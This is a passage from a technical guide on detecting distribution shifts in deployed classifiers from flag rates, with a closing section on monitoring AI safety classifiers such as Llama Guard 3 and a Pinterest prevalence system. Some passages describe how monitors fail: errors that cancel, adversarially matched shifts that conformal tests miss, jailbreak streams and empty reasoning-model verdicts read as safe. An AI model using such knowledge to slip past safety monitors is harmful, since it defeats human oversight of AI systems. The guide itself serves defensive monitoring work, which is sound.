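| 0.1 points | 917,000 | 2.5 years |

The formula uses the variance of the old rate, so it slightly underestimates the number of items needed to detect large rises. A more exact calculation for the rise to 18% gives about 490 items. The last row has little practical use, because the mix of patients will almost certainly change by more than that within two and a half years for harmless reasons.

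A change in prevalence takes more data to see, since the flag rate moves by only (TPR − FPR) times as much. For a rise in prevalence from 10% to 11%, the operator needs:

| What the operator counts | Change in the count | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1 point | 7,100 |
| Flags from the example classifier | 0.85 points | 12,700 |
| Flags from a classifier with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.20 | 0.4 points | 89,500 |

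The weak classifier needs seven times as many items as the example classifier because its signal is smaller and its many false positives add noise.

For a rare class, the number of flags matters more than the number of items. If the flag rate changes by a fraction c of itself, the formula becomes

expected number of flags ≈ 7.85 · (1 − r) / c²

To detect a 10% drop in flags, the operator therefore needs a sample large enough that about 785 flags would be expected without the drop. The pneumonia model flags 0.1% of patients, so this takes about 785,000 patients, or 75 years at a clinic that sees 200 a week. The fiftyfold jump in January is much easier to detect. An alarm that triggers at two or more flags among 60 patients has about 81% power to detect it and a false alarm rate of 0.2%.

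With several classes, the operator usually doesn't know in advance which one will change. Suppose a tenth of the items in one of ten equally common classes disappear, so its share drops from 10% to 9.1%. A test of that class alone needs about 8,500 items. A chi-squared test of all ten classes needs about 17,000, because it also has to allow for chance variation in the other nine. This helps explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that thinning out a class was hard to detect even with large batches.

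### The limit set by the reference set

In practice the expected rate comes from a reference set of m items, which has a chance error of its own. The smallest change that the operator can detect with 80% power is then

δ = 2.80 · √(r(1 − r) · (1/n + 1/m))

A larger batch shrinks the first fraction but leaves the second as it is. For an expected rate of 13.5%, this gives:

| Reference items | Smallest detectable change, unlimited batch | Batch needed for 4.5 points | Batch needed for 1 point |
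|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.8 points | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 830 | Impossible |
| 10,000 | 0.96 points | 470 | 110,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 points | 450 | 10,100 |

"Impossible" here means that the test can't reach 80% power at any batch size. Averaging over many batches doesn't help, because the operator compares all of them with the same reference. If the reference's flag rate is one percentage point too low by chance, every later batch's rate will look one point too high.

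### How the number of classes matters

Computer scientists have worked out the least data that any test needs to detect a change spread over k classes. They measure the change by ε, the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies. An ε of 0.1 means that 5% of the probability has moved from some classes to others.

Paninski (2008), in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, studied the case in which the expected frequencies are known and equal. The required number of items is proportional to √k/ε². The hardest shifts to detect are those in which half the classes grow slightly and the other half shrink slightly. A chi-squared test with 80% power needs the following numbers of items to detect such a shift with an ε of 0.1:

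| Classes | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 785 |
| 10 | 1,570 |
| 100 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 11,700 |

With 1,000 classes and the same error rates, Paninski's proof implies that no test can reliably detect all shifts of this size with fewer than about 3,400 items. A better test than chi-squared could therefore reduce the number of items needed by at most about 70%.

Paninski's own test is for samples with fewer items than classes, such as a few hundred new products that a shop sorts into thousands of classes. It counts the classes that occur exactly once. If some classes have become more common than others, repeats become more frequent and fewer classes occur only once. For the same reason, shared birthdays are least likely when birthdays are spread evenly over the year.

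When the expected frequencies come from a sample, Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, prove that each sample needs a number of items proportional to the larger of

k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and √k / ε²

The first expression is larger only if ε exceeds k^(−1/4), which is 0.56 for ten classes and 0.18 for 1,000. For the modest shifts that concern most operators, using an estimated reference therefore increases the required sample size by only a constant factor. In the two-class formula above, each sample must be twice as large as a batch tested against an exact rate. With samples of equal size, the optimal test takes the familiar chi-squared statistic, subtracts the number of classes that occur at least once, and compares the result with a suitable threshold.

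Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, show how far a larger reference can make up for a smaller batch. For large shifts over very many classes, quadrupling the reference halves the required batch size until the reference has about as many items as there are classes. Beyond that point, enlarging the reference reduces the required batch size by at most a constant factor. Their theorem requires ε to be above k^(−1/12), which is 0.32 for a million classes, so it has little bearing on a monitor with ten classes.

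Tolerating harmless drift takes more data still. If the operator in the running example accepts flag rates up to 15.5%, a one-sided 5% test needs about 1,350 items to detect a rise to 18%, compared with about 490 for a test of whether the rate has changed at all. With many classes the difference can be much larger. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) considers a test that must accept any shift smaller than ε₁ and detect any shift larger than ε₂. The data needed grow with √k if ε₁ is zero, but almost in proportion to k if ε₁ is half of ε₂, because the test then has to estimate the size of the shift instead of just looking for any sign of one.

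Allowing a small tolerance requires almost no extra samples. For k classes, Canonne and colleagues' results put the limit on such a tolerance at roughly the smaller of 1/√k and ε₂/k^(1/4), ignoring constant factors. With 100 classes and an ε₂ of 0.2, that is about 0.06. An operator with hundreds of classes who wants a larger tolerance may do better to merge them into a few groups that matter for decisions.

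### Errors that cancel out

Suppose the classifier in the running example begins to miss more than half of the positives and doubles its false positives at the same time. Its TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and its FPR rises from 0.05 to 0.10, while the prevalence stays at 10%. Per 10,000 items:

| | At validation | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 450 |
| Wrongly flagged | 450 | 900 |
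| Total flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Missed positives | 100 | 550 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| Precision | 67% | 33% |

The flag rate is 13.5% in both columns, so a test on the counts raises an alarm no more often than it would without a change. Cancellation happens whenever

π × fall in TPR = (1 − π) × rise in FPR

At a prevalence of 10%, a one-point rise in FPR offsets a nine-point drop in TPR, leaving the flag rate unchanged. In the extreme case, the classifier misses every positive and wrongly flags 15% of the negatives, but the flag rate is still 13.5%.

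More classes give the operator more counts to watch, but the number of possible errors grows faster. With two classes, the operator has one flag rate for detecting changes in two error rates and one class proportion. With ten classes, there are nine independent counts, 90 independent error rates and nine independent class proportions. If a classifier starts to label 30% of ones as sevens and 30% of sevens as ones, and each digit makes up 10% of the data, accuracy drops by six points and every count stays the same. Errors can also cancel across three classes, when equal numbers of items move from A to B, from B to C and from C to A.

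With more than two classes, even a pure label shift can be invisible, as in the earlier example of viral and bacterial pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues say that the confusion matrix is invertible in the typical case, where the classifier predicts each class more often for items of that class than for items of any other. With four classes this isn't quite enough. Here is a classifier that meets the condition:

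| Predicted class | True A | True B | True C | True D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/12 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 |
| B | 1/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 |
| C | 3/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| D | 3/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

If the true frequencies change from 25% each to 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%, the classifier still predicts every class 25% of the time. This classifier is right only 42% of the time. A classifier that correctly identifies more than half of the items in every class avoids the problem, because its confusion matrix is always invertible.

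### New answers for the same inputs

The counts also stay the same if the correct answers change but the inputs don't. Suppose 5.3% of all patients, who would previously have been healthy, now have a new form of pneumonia that doesn't show on X-rays. The classifier flags 5% of them, the same rate as for healthy patients. The overall prevalence rises from 10% to 15.3% and the TPR falls from 0.90 to about 0.61, but the flag rate stays at exactly 13.5% because the images are the same as before.

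The number of missed positives per 10,000 patients rises from 100 to about 600, and accuracy falls to 89.7%. Precision hardly changes, going from 67% to 69%, so an operator who checks only flagged patients would also miss the problem.

Adding other measurements of the inputs or outputs wouldn't reveal this change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested several substitutes for labels on such shifts, and all of them showed exactly zero change in every time window because, by design, the inputs hadn't changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring how much each input feature contributes to the predictions, but concedes that this method has the same limit.

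In practice, a change in the correct answers often comes with some change in the inputs. For example, the new disease might bring more patients with a cough to the clinic. The operator would detect the extra patients but would still have to find out that the classifier was missing them.

### Changes confined to a subgroup

Suppose 5% of the images come from one hospital ward, where a faulty scanner raises the FPR from 5% to 25%. The ward's flag rate rises from 13.5% to 31.5%, but the overall rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points, which takes about 11,300 items to detect. A test on the ward's own counts needs about 35 items from the ward, or about 700 items overall. If the operator tests 20 wards of this size with a Bonferroni correction, detection takes about 1,250 items overall, a ninth of what a test on the overall count needs.

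Accuracy can also fall because a subgroup grows. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, note that models often perform poorly on groups that were rare in training. They trained more than 10,000 models on 12 data sets with 20 methods, and found that existing methods make models more robust to only some kinds of subgroup shift. Suppose the classifier has the cancelling error rates from above on one group, so that the group's flag rate is 13.5%, the same as everyone else's, but accuracy is nine points lower. If the group grows from 5% to 40% of patients, overall accuracy falls by about three points and no flag rate changes. The operator would notice the shift only by counting how many items come from each group.

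Segment counts help only if the operator records the relevant attribute. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) proposes a test for whether two sets of images differ systematically, which needs no information about the patients. Detectors that judge one image at a time don't work here, because every image from a growing subgroup can look normal. They are better suited to finding a few strange items in an otherwise normal batch, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest using them when only about 10% of the items have changed.

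### How likely cancellation is

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that a shift in the inputs would leave a classifier's outputs unchanged without an adversary. They are probably right about exact cancellation in the running example. If separate causes lower the TPR to 0.45 and change the FPR, there is no reason to expect the new FPR to be exactly 10%.

With a batch of 1,000 items, the test has less than a 50% chance of raising an alarm if the FPR ends up anywhere between about 7.7% and 12.3%, a range wide enough to hit by accident. With 100,000 items, the range shrinks to between 9.8% and 10.2%.

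Some ordinary causes also make cancellation much more likely than chance:

- Many systems flag a fixed share of items, such as the 13.5% with the highest scores, because the staff can only review so many. Their flag rate is constant whatever happens to the classifier.
- Blurred images can make two similar classes harder to tell apart in both directions. If the classes are equally common and the confusion is symmetric, the errors cancel exactly. A TPR that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 while the FPR rises from 0.10 to 0.20 leaves the flag rate at 50%.
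- A disease that the inputs don't show leaves the flag rate unchanged, as in the example of the new pneumonia. The remark by Rabanser and colleagues doesn't cover this case, since the inputs stay the same.

Blur is somewhat easier to detect from the counts when the class is rare. In the running example, suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution and noise makes both distributions 50% wider. The TPR drops to 0.80 and the FPR rises to nearly 0.14. Because there are nine times as many negatives as positives, the added false positives outnumber the lost true positives, and the flag rate climbs to about 20%.

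An adversary can easily make changes cancel out. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) demonstrates this for betting tests. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits and monitored its confidence. He then replaced each digit with a handwritten letter, chosen at random from the five whose confidence scores were closest to the digit's. The test reacted no more to these letters than to digits, although it quickly detected a stream of letters that he hadn't selected by confidence.

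The mathematics behind this applies to any summary of the data, including class counts:

total difference = difference in the summary + average difference among items with the same summary

Here "difference" means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A test on predicted classes can detect only the first part. In the letter experiment, the first part was close to zero and the second was very large. However, the experiment monitored only a confidence score, which didn't show which digit the classifier had chosen. Matching the confidence scores doesn't guarantee that the predicted digits remain equally common, so a test on the counts might have caught the letters. An adversary who knew about both tests could match both the scores and the counts.

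An undetected shift may also be harmless. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of numbers in which the first helps to predict the second, and monitored how well the second agreed with the prediction. Moving the average of the pairs from (0, 0) to (20, 10) caused no reaction, while a much smaller move to (2, 2) produced overwhelming evidence of a change. The larger move preserved the relation between the two numbers, so the predictions remained as good as before. He leaves open whether perfectly hidden shifts are rare or even impossible for the flexible models used in practice. His later paper shows how to construct such shifts for a wide range of scores, but doesn't show how often they occur naturally.

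The assumption that cancellation needs an adversary is more reasonable for a full set of scores than for a single flag rate, because the whole distribution of scores would have to stay the same. The assumption is a poor reason to rely on the flag rate alone.

### What other checks recover

Soft scores can reveal cancelling errors if the new errors have different scores from the old flags. Take the score bands from the earlier scanner example, and suppose that half of the previously detected positives now score below 0.5 and that the additional false positives score between 0.5 and 0.8. Per 1,000 items, the expected counts are:

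| Score | At validation | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 79 | 44 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 56 | 91 |
| Below 0.5 | 865 | 865 |

Each column has 135 flags, but a chi-squared test on the three bands would detect the change with about 260 items. If the new false positives had the same scores as the lost true positives, the test would not detect it.

Tests on the inputs can catch changes that don't show up in the scores. The operator can compare newly flagged items with flagged items from the reference set, and unflagged items with unflagged ones. This tests directly for changes within each predicted class, which the counts don't measure. But such tests also react to harmless changes, such as brighter images. In Hallberg Szabadváry's earlier paper, adding a score for how far a pair lies from the old average makes the large move visible, even though that move did no harm.

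The following table shows which checks can detect each kind of hidden change:

| Hidden change | Soft scores | Segment counts | Tests on inputs | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling errors or swaps | If the new errors have different scores | If the errors fall in different segments | If the items look different | Yes |
| Errors in a small subgroup | Weakly | Yes, if the operator records the group | If the items look different | Only with many labels |
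| Growth of a group with more errors | If its scores differ | Yes, from the group's size | If its items look different | Yes |
| New answers for the same inputs | No | No | No | Yes |

Only labels can detect all four. A standing random sample, in which reviewers label a few items every week whether or not there has been an alarm, has the same sample-size problem as any other count. With an error rate of 5.5% at validation, 80% power requires about:

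| Change | Fall in accuracy | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling errors | 9 points | 70 |
| Pneumonia that doesn't show on X-rays | 4.8 points | 220 |
| Any loss equal to the two-point tolerance | 2 points | 1,100 |
| Faulty scanner in one ward | 0.9 points | 5,300 |

At 50 labels a week, the operator could detect the cancelling errors within two weeks but would need about five months to detect a two-point loss. About 20 labels from the affected ward would be enough to detect the faulty scanner, so it makes sense to draw part of the sample separately from each important segment.

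Rabanser and colleagues suggest another way to reduce labeling. A domain classifier picks out the new items that look least like the reference data, and reviewers label only those. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. Accuracy on these items can be much worse than overall accuracy, so the result is more useful as a warning than as an estimate. The method also doesn't help detect the new pneumonia, because those patients' X-rays look no more unusual than anyone else's. Reviewers will find those patients only if they check a random sample that includes unflagged items and have better evidence than the X-ray.

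## Watching the flag rate of an AI safety classifier

AI safety classifiers screen prompts to a language model, the model's responses, or social media posts, and flag whatever seems to break a written policy. Violations are usually rare, so a random sample of a few hundred items may contain none. Labels are expensive because trained reviewers have to read unpleasant material. A news event or product launch can change the traffic within hours, and operators also revise their policies and models.

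The flag rate of an AI safety classifier doesn't show how often it errs. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses to check messages to and from its AI agents, and reports two error rates measured on a benchmark of 2,180 labelled messages. The false-approved rate is the share of unacceptable messages that the filter lets through (1 − TPR), and the false-blocked rate is the share of legitimate messages that it blocks (FPR). When the filter had only a general description of the agent, its false-approved rate was 25.0% and its false-blocked rate was about 3.7%. With a refined list of permitted requests, the rates were 4.7% and 3.6%.

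If 0.5% of real messages are unacceptable, the formula for r gives a block rate of about 4.1% for both versions, even though one lets through five times as many unacceptable messages as the other.

### Monitors tested on constructed shifts

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports 800 runs with four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The monitor used the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with its frozen reference. Its alarm threshold came from 50 streams without a shift.

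All 800 streams eventually set off an alarm. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift set off no alarm, which happened in 86.8% of runs. The other runs were false alarms, not missed shifts. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts, but it varied with the classifier and the shift. For paraphrased requests, it was 28 to 35 prompts for the two small classifiers and 70 to 86 for two larger language models, Llama Guard 3 (eight billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (nine billion).

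These results come from an extreme change. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless, so the class proportions almost reversed. The experiment measured whether the scores changed, not whether the classifiers became less accurate. For one kind of shift, the software also cut off each text after 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless material from two thirds of these texts.

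Smaller changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation, the KS monitor reached 80% power only when new prompts made up at least 20% of the stream. A CUSUM chart detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts, but the chart started exactly when the shift did, and the scores came from a simplified distribution. One classifier's false alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including computer code and creative writing. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using traffic as varied as the real stream.

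Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, introduced new content gradually and counted events more closely related to errors. They trained small models on Llama Guard 3's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict was correct. A language model applying a written policy supplied the correct answers for training. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Among passed items, count those whose verdict has an estimated probability of being correct below 0.5 and, separately, below 0.95. Do the same for blocked items, which gives four counters.
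2. Estimate each counter's normal rate from 2,000 items of clean traffic.
3. Set the alarm thresholds by replaying these items in 4,000 artificial streams of 19,000 items.
4. Run a CUSUM chart on each counter and raise an alarm when any of them reaches its threshold.

They injected ten categories of content, such as fraud and disinformation, that the small models had not seen in training. Each category's share of the traffic rose from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. A category reaches that share after about 7,300 items, about 420 of which belong to it.

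The false alarm guarantee is weak for a busy service: 70% confidence that the monitor will raise no false alarm over 19,000 unchanged items. In tests, 14 of 90 unchanged streams set off a false alarm, although all 90 were variations of a single stream. At 200,000 items a day, that rate would mean one or two false alarms a day. A KS test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms on the same 90 streams. The small models may therefore add little to detection, though a fair comparison would need equal false alarm rates.

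A third monitor, based on ATC, raised an alarm on every unchanged stream. The share of low-confidence items was 6.1% in its calibration data and 7.3% in later clean traffic, and its threshold didn't allow for a difference that large.

Sandoval and Topcu argue that the block rate misses harmful items that the classifier lets through. This is true, but a new category usually also contains some items that the classifier blocks, so the block rate may still move. They did not include the block rate among the monitors they compared, so it is unclear how much later it would have reacted than those monitors.

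They also tested successive campaigns, adding the new category to the reference traffic after each successful repair. In two of five such sequences, the fourth or fifth campaign caused no alarm because the reference already contained so much attack material, more than half in one sequence. Labelling began only after an alarm, so nobody could check whether these campaigns were harmless.

### What the predicted share of toxic comments added

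Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, monitored the predicted share of toxic comments together with six other measures. In one experiment, they trained a model on older comments from news sites and applied it to 6,500 comments from 2017. In the other, they applied a model trained on a different collection to DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The main changes from the reference data, in percentage points, were:

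| Measure | News comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of toxic comments | −0.11 | +16.53 |
| Average predicted probability of toxicity | −0.07 | +14.09 |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | +1.23 | +13.11 |

On the news comments, the predicted toxic share barely moved while the model missed more toxic comments. If the true toxic share was the same in both periods, wrongly flagged comments must have increased by about 1.1 points, nearly cancelling the increase in missed ones. Only the measure of missed toxic comments and two measures of attacks on people's identity raised an alarm. All three used human annotations, and none of the label-free measures reacted. On DynaHate, the predicted share changed sharply, but so did the average probability and the model's uncertainty. Neither experiment showed a shift that only the predicted share detected.

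The flag rate may be more helpful in ordinary traffic. The published error rates imply that about half of the 2017 comments were toxic, so a fall in the TPR of about 2.5 points and a rise in the FPR of about 2.2 points nearly cancelled out. If only 0.4% of comments were toxic, the same changes would raise the flag rate by about 2.2 points, which would be obvious.

### Updates to the underlying model

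Some safety classifiers are small models that read embeddings, the numbers a language model computes from a text. Updating the language model changes these numbers, and the classifier may stop working. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this by adding noise to embeddings of online comments. The probability that a toxic comment scored higher than a harmless one fell from at least 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. But the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

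The experiment shows that confidence can stay high in a broken classifier, but it provides little evidence about how often real updates cause this. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble a real update. They also describe the critical amount of noise as a rotation of about one degree, but their own formula for random noise gives a rotation of about 30 degrees for an embedding with 896 dimensions. Rerunning the stored reference items before each release tests directly whether the update has broken the classifier.

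### Measuring prevalence with sampled labels

Pinterest measures the true prevalence of violating content separately from its enforcement classifiers. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for more than a year. They define prevalence as the share of views that go to violating content, so a widely seen image counts for more than one that hardly anyone opens. The procedure has three main steps:

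1. Draw a random sample of the day's content, with each item's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model.
2. Have a language model label each sampled item according to the written policy.
3. Weight the labels to undo the oversampling of risky items.

With yᵢ equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ for the risk score, the estimate is in essence

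prevalence = Σ (yᵢ / sᵢ) / Σ (1 / sᵢ), summed over the sampled items

If two items have the same number of views, one with a risk score of 0.5 is ten times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.05, but it counts a tenth as much in the estimate. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. In production, this method increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Favoring high scores too strongly makes the estimate noisier, because a few low-scoring items then carry very large weights. In a simulation, sampling by the fourth power of the score made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself.

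The precision of a prevalence estimate for a rare category depends mainly on how many violations the sample contains. With a prevalence of 0.1% and 10,000 equally weighted labels a day, a daily sample would contain about ten violations, and the 95% interval would be roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. Even a doubling from one day to the next would often not be statistically significant. Averaging over a week narrows the margin of error from 0.06 to 0.023 percentage points, but prevalence would still have to change by almost half between two weeks for the change to be reliably detected.

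Dobi and colleagues report that their system can detect weekly relative changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%, using 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. By their formula, detecting a 5% change with 10,000 daily labels requires roughly 900 violations in each day's sample. The rarest categories are unlikely to have that many, even with risk-based sampling. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check this.

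Errors by the labelling model cause a further problem. The measured prevalence follows the formula for r, with the labelling model's TPR and FPR. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%. A rise in the FPR to 0.2% would increase the measured figure by about half, even if the content stayed the same. To keep such changes apart from changes in the content, Pinterest uses several checks:

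- It records the versions of the model, prompt and policy behind every result, and fixes the model version where possible.
- It tests the labelling model on items that experts have already labelled. If the model's answers to the same items change, new content can't be the cause.
- It sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, who provide fresh estimates of the TPR and FPR on current content.
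- After an alert, it labels the same items again and asks experts to check the violations that affect the estimate most. If the labelling model was at fault, it corrects the affected days with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

The last check works better for a rise than for a fall. Experts can spot harmless items wrongly flagged as violations by reviewing a few positives, but to find missed violations they have to search many items that the model labelled harmless. More labels don't always help. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in the mix of topics contribute more to daily fluctuations than sampling error does.

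### A monitoring plan for 200,000 items a day

Suppose a safety classifier screens 200,000 items a day and flags 1,000 (0.5%) of them. An initial audit finds that, on an ordinary day, 600 flags are correct, 400 are wrong and the classifier misses 200 violations. The prevalence of violations is therefore 0.4%, the TPR 75%, the FPR 0.2% and the precision 60%.

The expected flag rate should come from several weeks of live traffic, with a separate figure for each day of the week. For a new version of the classifier, the operator can collect this data in shadow mode, in which it processes real traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Pal and colleagues use such a mode to find legitimate requests that their lists don't cover. Running the old and new versions on the same items also shows how much of a change in the flag rate comes from the update.

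If the items were independent and nothing else varied, the daily number of flags would have a standard deviation of √(200,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 32. Limits three standard deviations from the expected 1,000 flags would be about 905 and 1,095. But real traffic varies more. Suppose eight weeks of history show a standard deviation of 80 flags between days of the same kind. The average of eight Mondays then has a standard error of 28, so the difference between a new Monday and that average has a standard deviation of about 85. The limits become 745 and 1,255, and an ordinary day falls outside them about once a year, while the narrower limits would cause an alarm on one ordinary day in four.

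With such wide limits, a modest change takes a long time to detect. If the daily average rises by 85 flags, the count takes about 44 days to cross the upper limit. A pair of CUSUM charts, one for rises and one for falls, detects the change in about ten days. Each day's step in the chart for rises is (count − expected count)/85 − 0.5, and the chart for falls reverses the sign of the difference. The alarm threshold is 5. If the days are independent and roughly normal, the two charts together raise a false alarm about every 465 days.

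Each language, product, policy category and type of item (prompt or response) should have its own expected rate. Suppose a language with 2% of the traffic normally has 20 flags a day. If that count doubles, the total rises only from 1,000 to 1,020, which is well within the limits. Chance causes most of the variation in a segment this small, so the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, is a reasonable guide. If one false alarm a year for a rise is acceptable across 20 such segments, the upper limit for each is 38 flags. A doubled count would then have a slightly better than even chance of exceeding the limit on any given day.

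### What a falling flag rate could mean

Suppose the flag rate drops from 0.5% to 0.4%. With the traffic unchanged, that means 800 flags a day, and the CUSUM chart for falls would typically raise an alarm after about three days. At least four explanations fit:

| | Ordinary day | Fewer violations | More missed violations | Fewer wrong flags | More harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
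| Correct flags | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong flags | 400 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Flag rate | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Missed violations | 200 | 133 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Precision | 60% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

A product launch could produce the numbers in the last column. The flag rate falls even though reviewers have 200 more flags to handle, so the operator should monitor the flag count and the item count as well as the rate.

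A software fault can also lower the flag rate. Some systems use a reasoning model, which generates hidden intermediate text before it answers, as the safety classifier. If the limit on output length is too low, the model may reach it before giving a verdict. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports that, with a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. If the software treats an empty answer as "safe", the flag rate falls without any error message. The operator should therefore count empty answers separately.

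Precision is 50% whether there are fewer violations or the classifier misses more of them, so auditors have to check unflagged items too. About 0.07% of unflagged items are violations in the first case and 0.2% in the second. Telling the two cases apart with error probabilities below 5% takes about 8,000 randomly chosen unflagged items, which is a lot for human reviewers.

Labeling mainly the high-scoring unflagged items, as in the earlier audit, can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If 90% of the missed violations are among the top 2% of unflagged items, about 180 labels from that group are enough. But that assumption may be too optimistic. When Sandoval and Topcu gave their error-detecting models only Llama Guard 3's score instead of its internal state, the share of missed violations they caught on one data set fell from 35% to 10%. Llama Guard 3 had confidently rated many of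 the missed violations "safe", so a search near the threshold would not have found them.

A reasonable weekly audit could therefore combine three random samples:

- 200 flagged items, which give the precision to within about seven percentage points
- 180 high-scoring unflagged items, for early signs of missed violations
- 8,000 items from all unflagged traffic, which a language model labels first

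If the labelling model has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, it will label about 15 of the 8,000 items as violations in an ordinary week, and roughly half of those labels will be correct. Human reviewers would check these 15 along with the two smaller samples, about 400 items in total. They should also regularly check some items that the labelling model marks as harmless, especially if that model resembles the safety classifier, since the two may miss the same violations.
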